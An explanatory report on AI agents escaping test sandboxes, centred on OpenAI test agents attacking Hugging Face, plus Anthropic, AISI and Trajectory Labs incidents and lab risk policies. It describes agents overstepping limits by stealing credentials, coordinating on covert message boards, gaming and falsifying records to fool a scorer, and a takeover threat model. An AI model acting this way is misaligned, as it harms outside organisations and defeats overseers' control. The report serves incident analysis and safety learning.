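Simulations are good for showing that a model can do something, and that it sometimes will under stated conditions. Testers can repeat the same situation hundreds of times, or change one detail, such as how clearly the instructions forbid outside targets, and see whether the model does it more or less often. Live tests are poorly suited to this because the internet changes between runs and each run may harm someone.

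A simulation cannot show whether the model would have done the same to real people. If Astra treated its victims as probably invented, it may not have treated attacking them as harmful, and the 29.2% figure would be too high. If it responded to signs that somebody was watching for attacks, the figure could be too low. A live test does not fully remove this doubt, because models sometimes misclassify real work as a test, as Hsu and Arnesen's figures show. A live test does show how real software and real people respond, including in ways that no designer thought to simulate. However, a developer can gather some of that evidence by monitoring ordinary use with the safeguards on.

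A simulation still has to be secure, since an agent that gets out of it is on a live network. Building one also takes a lot of work. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, which imitates the computer network of a company with valuable research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, the first time the institute tried to use it. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded.

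The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that either model could do the same to a company watching for intruders. AISI still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before. Both models completed the test, so AISI can no longer use success on it to determine which is more capable.

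## What happened when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a hacking test in which OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, without internet access. Nobody at OpenAI planned the attack or noticed it at the time, but it followed several decisions to continue or restart work with agents that had already got past the limits set on them.

OpenAI published a technical report on these events on 26 August 2026. The same day, two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They focused on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July, using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ actions and reasoning.

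### A closed test with a shared service

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data as proof that it broke in. OpenAI turned off its filters against hacking for these tasks to measure the models' maximum capability.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

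Programming work often requires extra software packages, so OpenAI let agents install them from an internal store. The store ran on JFrog's Artifactory software, and agents using it didn't need to connect directly to public websites. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

A machine with no connections would have been safer. But an agent that lacked a necessary package might then have failed a task it could otherwise have solved, and the test would have underestimated its ability. The compromise's weakness was that many agents used the same store, which linked sandboxes that OpenAI wanted to keep separate and could itself reach the internet.

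### The warnings from May to July

The first signs appeared in training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to get outside through the package store and failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. On 13 May an agent searched Hugging Face for the same file, using a login token that a user of the site had exposed online.

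By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Others used exposed tokens to create content on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later attack. Around this time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI reports no pause or repair in response.

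A month later, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package store. On 27 June a security monitor flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

That decision was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. The agents' job was to hack, so a network scan during the test might have looked like a side effect of normal work. But the responders knew that the agents had gone beyond their assigned targets.

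The run continued for another week, until heavy traffic from the agents made the store unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised user and other evidence of a takeover. They shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, built a new copy and closed the flaw that had given the agents control. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

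These repairs fixed the flaw the agents had found but did not address their tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' messages mattered. Staff who responded to the June alert had seen the board, but that information had not reached those leaders.

### From the restart to the disclosure

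The new runs involved tens of thousands of agents. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board. About 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July an agent found and shared working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted private information from one of Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on the company's systems. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of part of one server, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had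 been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and that Hugging Face had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

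OpenAI's monitoring raised the next alert on 19 July, because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

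On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from its research environment and cut off most of that environment's outside connections. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It missed a version from the same family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

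### The harm to Hugging Face and others

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys for the company's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging, and downloaded four private collections of its source code. They also copied users' private data and placed some of it in public areas of the site, partly in encrypted form.

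Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or applications. An agent proposed a change to private source code, but the change never became part of the product.

The company also had to work out what had happened. Its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents harmed other outsiders too. They broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base, stored files in a user's account on another, unnamed service, and acted in the names of several Hugging Face users.

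Hugging Face escaped much worse damage partly because causing it would not have been useful to the agents. One agent noticed that a key it held could restart or delete working servers, and wrote that it should hold back because of the ethical risk. It continued to use other stolen credentials.

### What were the agents trying to achieve?

Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without breaking into the target. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the data. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' joint effort then went into getting past this check, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any agent could have cheated successfully by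 handing in the data, without attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely and note that the two motives are often hard to separate. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them and want to influence the scorer.

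The investigators also describe much more cooperation than OpenAI does. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that the rest could learn from the result. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but very few stayed out of it. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents did observe some limits. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for private data, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

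The two accounts conflict over whether agents managed to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The falsified entries were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use different records from those it gave the investigators.

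Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the training that produced the behaviour and the quality of the company's response, so the evidence on those two subjects comes only from OpenAI.

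### Impossible tasks, persistence and rewarded cheating

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a solved one (93/22 divided by 7/78).

Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate, from ExploitGym's creators, that 30–40% of tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. If that estimate is right, models have produced correct answers to some of those tasks, perhaps by cheating.

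The test included tasks that had no honest solution. These would have been harmless if the agents had given up, but OpenAI had trained its research model not to give up easily. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do, in order to measure their full ability. Agents would spend days looking for a solution, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

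Training had also rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, it had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI reviewed old records of the model's reasoning and found that cheating and forbidden probing had become more common as training went on.

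OpenAI thinks the message board had a similar origin. The company had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to improvise when the tool was missing. In one training run, the overall rate of forbidden messages stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply, such as agents sharing data they should have kept apart.

The research model was also in training during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Leaving the May warnings unanswered may therefore have affected the model's later behavior as well as security. If agents earned high scores with help from the board, training would have strengthened the behavior that returned in July. OpenAI's findings fit this explanation, but the company has not published a comparison with a model trained after the gap was closed.

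### Would the public product have behaved this way?

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs as it does in the public product, with standing instructions to stay within bounds and the software that connects it to its tools. OpenAI reports this result for ChatGPT in one passage and for its programming tool Codex in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

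The effect of such a drop depends on how common the behaviour was before, which OpenAI does not say. Suppose 20,000 agents each have an independent chance *p* of starting an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>20,000</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, this is about 86%, and a 100-fold reduction in *p* cuts it to about 2%. But if *p* starts at 1 in 100, the same reduction leaves it at 1 in 10,000, so the chance of an attack is still about 86%. A single attack may draw in many more agents, as in July, when hundreds joined after one agent succeeded.

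The result is reassuring about customers' use of the model, and it means that a test without the production setting can greatly exaggerate how often the public product would misbehave. But OpenAI ran its research agents without that setting, close to its own systems, so the danger of the test depends on how often the model misbehaves without the setting.

OpenAI may also have removed more protection than the test required. Measuring hacking ability requires turning off filters that block hacking, but it may not require omitting an instruction to leave other people's systems alone. OpenAI could check by running the solvable tasks with and without that instruction. If the scores are the same, it has no reason to leave the instruction out.

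However, an instruction does not guarantee that agents will comply. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents' prompts clearly told them to use only the intended flaw. OpenAI's report does not include the prompts' exact wording, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Could OpenAI have learned this more cheaply?

Consistent with the learning argument, OpenAI learned from the July tests that agents it thought were isolated could organise themselves, that its training had rewarded behaviour it did not want, and that its monitoring had missed an attack lasting several days. Other users of the package software also benefited. Willison notes that, in its release notes for a repaired version, JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

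But much of this was available before anyone attacked Hugging Face:

| Lesson | Earliest sign that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate sandboxes will pass messages through a shared service | 12–13 May, in training |
| Agents will use logins that strangers have exposed | 13 May, in training |
| The package store offers a route to the internet | 26 May |
| Agents can take administrator control of research systems | 26 June, in ExploitGym |
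| Agents can break into another company's working systems | 11 July |
| Hundreds of agents will join such an attack | 11 July |

OpenAI worked out some of these events only later, but by 5 July its staff had seen the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of the package store. If OpenAI had stopped the tests then to investigate, it would have lost some time, but Hugging Face would probably have been spared. OpenAI could also have discovered the rewarded cheating, since it later found it by rereading records of earlier training.

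The last two lessons are harder to learn safely. Having hundreds of agents attack a simulated company might have been enough to learn them, but building one takes time. AISI spent five months on a single simulated network. OpenAI restarted its tests to measure hacking ability, not to learn these lessons, and it could not measure that ability well while the agents were cheating.

The early signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI says that knowing about the attack helped it search its records for similar behaviour. The attack also got more attention than any warning had. The June alert led to a decision by on-call staff, while the July attack led to a company-wide investigation. If organisations take a danger seriously only after it has hurt someone, they may learn more from a harmful incident than from a warning. That is a reason to give small warnings more weight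 inside the company, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be harmed so that OpenAI could learn.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let an agent out. It has changed its training to discourage unsafe behaviour and to make models more honest about what they have done. Automated monitors now read the reasoning of frontier models during reinforcement learning and tests, whereas before the attack they mainly covered internal programming work. OpenAI later paused some training and tightened its approval rules.

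OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had already studied the attack in detail when it made the claim. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue. A new rule addresses that failure more directly. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

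Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Helen Toner of Georgetown University called for far more detail so that people could learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The two accounts of 26 August provided much of that detail.

### A step towards takeover, or an outlier?

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, speaking for herself rather than METR, felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her starting point was the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test or look at an answer file. She meant how far the behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not that a takeover had a 50% chance of happening.

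Cotra expected that within about six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. These agents might weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of how it developed later systems, and eventually of much more. She also feared that future agents would focus on deceiving people instead of an automatic scorer, so there might never be another warning as clear as this one.

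OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" arising from a rare combination of impossible tasks and agents that kept trying for a long time and sent each other messages. Several facts support this more modest reading. The behaviour became much rarer in the production setting. The agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account reports any lasting aim beyond that. They also spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, unlike the patient strategy a takeover would require.

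The attack was more of an outlier in its size than in the behaviour behind it. Agents had improvised message boards and broken out of their limits since May, on tasks as ordinary as filling in a spreadsheet. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control of the package store. These cases make it hard to blame everything on one unlucky test, but they don't establish Cotra's forecast, which assumes another jump as large as the last. Wijk and colleagues could not settle whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, because that question was outside the scope OpenAI set for their investigation.

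## How often do risky experiments go wrong?

Nobody outside the AI companies can say how often risky experiments harm outsiders, because developers rarely publish both their incidents and the number of runs in which one could have occurred. But several cases are known. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins, and cases involving other developers soon followed.

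### The known cases

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists many of the incidents that had become public by late October. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes another OpenAI case, and Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* covers four that OpenAI published in October. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes a later case from the research company Trajectory Labs.

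During training on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the company also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

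| Date (2026) | Developer or tester | Experiment | Intended limit | Effect on outsiders | Who discovered it | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Hacking tests with Irregular | No internet access | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| May | Google | Hacking test run by Irregular | Unclear | Break-ins at three companies | Unclear | About 4 months |
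| 18 June | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, with no access to personal data | Unclear | 98 days |
| June | OpenAI | Four agent tests | Varied, including no internet access | Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet; copying of non-public data | OpenAI | About 4 months |
| Unclear | Meta | Hacking test run by Irregular | No internet access | Break-in at one company | Unclear | Unclear (public on 5 August) |
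| Unclear | OpenAI | Hacking test run by Irregular | No internet access | Break-in at one website | Irregular | Unclear (public on 4 August) |
| 18 July | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and doing tasks on random webpages | Unclear | False tip to Philadelphia police about a murder, which they never received because it was marked as spam | Unclear | 83 days |
| 25–28 July | AISI | Hacking test of seven models | Simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Attempts to deceive and attack real people | AISI | 7 days after discovery |
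| 20 September | OpenAI | Training run | Restricted internet access | Contact with an outside chatbot | OpenAI | About 5 days |
| 20 October | Trajectory Labs | Agents given an impossible task | Unclear | Attempts to get private data from Epoch AI | Epoch AI | At most 27 days |

There were fewer separate mistakes than rows in the table. Irregular, which builds and runs hacking tests, was involved in four of the cases. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A single fault at a shared supplier can affect several developers, so a developer cannot treat its competitors' tests as independent evidence that its own are safe.

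The public often learned of an incident because somebody outside the company asked or looked. Google confirmed its case after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare intrusion and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged not disclosing the episode.

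### Anthropic's three break-ins

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

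The models were looking for a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

One fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target and broke into the real company's systems instead, where it obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

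Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped without being told to.

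Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. The false information explains why the attacks started, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

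Anthropic learned from the tests how its models respond when a simulation turns out to be real, though it had not set out to learn this. It accepts that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the harm.

### An impossible task on a live website

Trajectory Labs took more of its risk on purpose. It wanted to know what agents would do with an impossible task, so it asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist. The problems were supposedly part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The lab repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up.

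On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private test records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours it had received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

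Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate staff, though some did. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on impossible tasks and agents that would not give up. Trajectory Labs deliberately combined the two in an experiment where the agents could reach a real organisation. The outcome supports OpenAI's explanation. A copy of the website with no route to the internet would have spared Epoch AI's staff from dealing with the agents. It could have provided similar evidence, though somewhat weaker, since agents that recognised the copy might have behaved differently.

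### Ten of 122 runs at AISI

The clearest published rate comes from AISI's unfiltered tests with internet access. In July the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

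Incidents occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. If every run had the same independent chance of an incident, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would be about 4% to 14%. This calculation counts runs rather than the 19 actions because several of those actions belonged to a single attempt.

The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one problematic run, used a login that another company's agent had left in public. One bad run could therefore lead to others, so the real uncertainty is larger than the width of the interval.

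The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates do not apply to ordinary tests. AISI says it already restricted network access in all its other evaluations. In this one, nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems alone, and faulty instructions in some runs led an agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Those faults do not explain all of the behavior, since agents sometimes went outside the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

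The rate also depends on which runs are counted. AISI calculated its figures for the evaluation that had set off a security alert, and a test chosen because something went wrong in it will show a higher rate than one chosen at random. Anthropic searched a much wider range of runs and found six break-ins in 141,006, which is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but it includes failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

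Anthropic later studied Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's test. The Associated Press reports that the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers. So a false belief that everything was simulated cannot fully explain the attack. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

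### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 incidents from a wider range of work. It accompanies the May 2026 Frontier Risk Report on agents inside four AI companies. METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

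Twenty-five of the 44 incidents (57%) involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if the companies had applied it.

The 57% is a share of known incidents, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. The finding about erased evidence is also less reassuring than it seems, because an agent that succeeded in erasing the evidence would probably not appear in the catalogue. METR's result is more useful as practical advice, because many failures leave plain traces in records that companies already keep, and they can find these traces without inventing a new kind of monitor.

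### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a developer runs a test *n* times without an incident. If each run has an independent chance *p* of an incident, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 30,000 further runs would produce about 90 incidents. That many runs is realistic, since OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents when it restarted its hacking tests in July. The five models with no incidents in AISI's test had a total of only 44 runs, so their combined rate could be almost 7%, more than twice the rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

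This calculation assumes that the developer notices every incident. Before its review, Anthropic knew of no break-ins in its 141,006 runs, so the formula would have put the highest plausible rate at about 2 in 100,000. The review found previously unnoticed break-ins at a rate of about 4 in 100,000, twice that upper limit.

If monitoring catches only a share *m* of incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate after *n* runs with no detected incidents rises to 3/(*m*·*n*). For example, if monitoring catches one incident in ten, 1,000 runs with no detected incidents are compatible with a rate as high as 3%.

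Financiarul reports that OpenAI discovered three of the four June cases only in August or September. In one of the four, a model changed an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators what it had done. In another, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its first request. A second AI model was checking the work, but it did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. Developers who rely on such a checker will count too few incidents. Training on its scores may also reward the behaviour it misses.

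A record of runs without incident also becomes weaker evidence of safety as models change. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Thousands of safe runs with a model that gives up easily are weak evidence of how a model that keeps trying for days will behave.

### When the safety argument is wrong

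A developer may have too few runs to measure a small risk, and may calculate it instead from what it knows about the model and the sandbox. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that such a calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the harmful event and A the claim that the argument is sound. The full risk is then

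P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of harm if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance of harm if it is not.

Suppose a developer states a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The full risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possible flaw. Better calculations within the same argument would barely help, because even if the stated risk fell to zero, the full risk would still be ten in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce the full risk to about six in a million.

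The flaw can be as simple as a wrong assumption about internet access. Anthropic's tests would have posed little danger to outsiders if the models had been offline as assumed, but they were connected. Testing the connection might have revealed the mistake, whereas a more precise estimate of what Claude could do inside a sealed network would not have.

One weakness of the formula is that both numbers about the flaw are usually guesses. If a critic says that a flawed argument would mean a one in ten chance of harm, the full risk in the example rises to about 1,000 in a million. A flawed argument may also have overstated the danger. A developer can make the guesses less arbitrary by recording how often an assumption such as "no internet access" turns out to be false. It can also add separate layers of protection, so that a mistake about one is less likely to cause harm.

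### What the published figures leave out

Counts of OpenAI's incidents vary widely. The company's reporting page listed 19 in October, according to Financiarul. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California counted 80 in a lawsuit. In September, unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

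These figures measure different things. The tens of thousands include failed attempts, and some come from tests in which the companies tried to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The 19 are cases that OpenAI chose to publish.

An exact count of incidents would not give a rate without the total number of runs. Mills's sources say that companies such as Anthropic conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. A total of 30,000 incidents would be a rate of 10% in 300,000 runs, but 0.1% in 30 million. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 are more informative because readers know which runs they cover. The model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way, so the percentage should not be applied to normal use.

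Most near misses are also missing from the record. In AISI's test, a real person had to turn down malicious code, but a developer that recorded only successful attacks would have recorded none. Such cases matter because a more capable model might succeed where this one failed.

OpenAI has begun to disclose some incidents that did little or no visible damage. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they were not supposed to use, or passed messages between training environments that should have been separate. The earliest dated from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. The company now aims to report straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties take longer, so the public may wait longest to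 hear about incidents that affected outsiders. The procedure also depends on an employee noticing and flagging the case.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. Investigators need these records to tell whether an incident arose from the system itself, its surroundings or the agent's misunderstanding of its task. All three seem to have contributed to Anthropic's break-ins, since the models ran without their usual filters, had an unintended internet connection and mistook real targets for simulated ones.

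Developers could estimate how many incidents they miss by adding staged ones to their records and counting how many their monitors find. If the monitors found 60 of 100 staged incidents and also found ten real ones, the estimated total of real incidents would be about 17. That estimate would be too low if real agents hid their actions better than the people who staged the incidents.

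## How do laboratories decide that a risk in development is acceptable?

Developers have to decide whether to start a training run, even though their past incidents are only a rough guide to how dangerous it will be. The largest companies have published policies for such decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies planned to test for dangerous abilities during training, before release and after release. They also set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were not good enough, though some of those conditions have since changed.

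### Which rules apply before release?

OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and the *Preparedness Framework* applies this requirement even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy the model.

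OpenAI's High and Critical levels cover biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these fields because the dangers seemed plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it judged that several other dangers, including a model's ability to act alone for long periods or to undermine safeguards, did not yet meet all these criteria. It kept those as research topics without setting levels for them.

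OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its growth, make the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in these rules. OpenAI did not conclude that any model might be Critical until August, when it assessed Astra, so the requirement for safeguards during development probably did not apply to the research model behind most of the attack. The framework covered the model's hacking skill but had no level for a tendency to break out of a test.

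A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly fills this gap by including loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. However, OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The policy applies mainly to externally deployed models and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

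Under this policy, OpenAI can approve further development if the residual risk (what remains once all planned safeguards are in place) is acceptable. It must write down why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes could make that reasoning invalid. Listing these changes gives staff a reason to reopen a decision. For example, an approval that depended on a sandbox having no internet connection would lapse as soon as somebody discovered that it had one.

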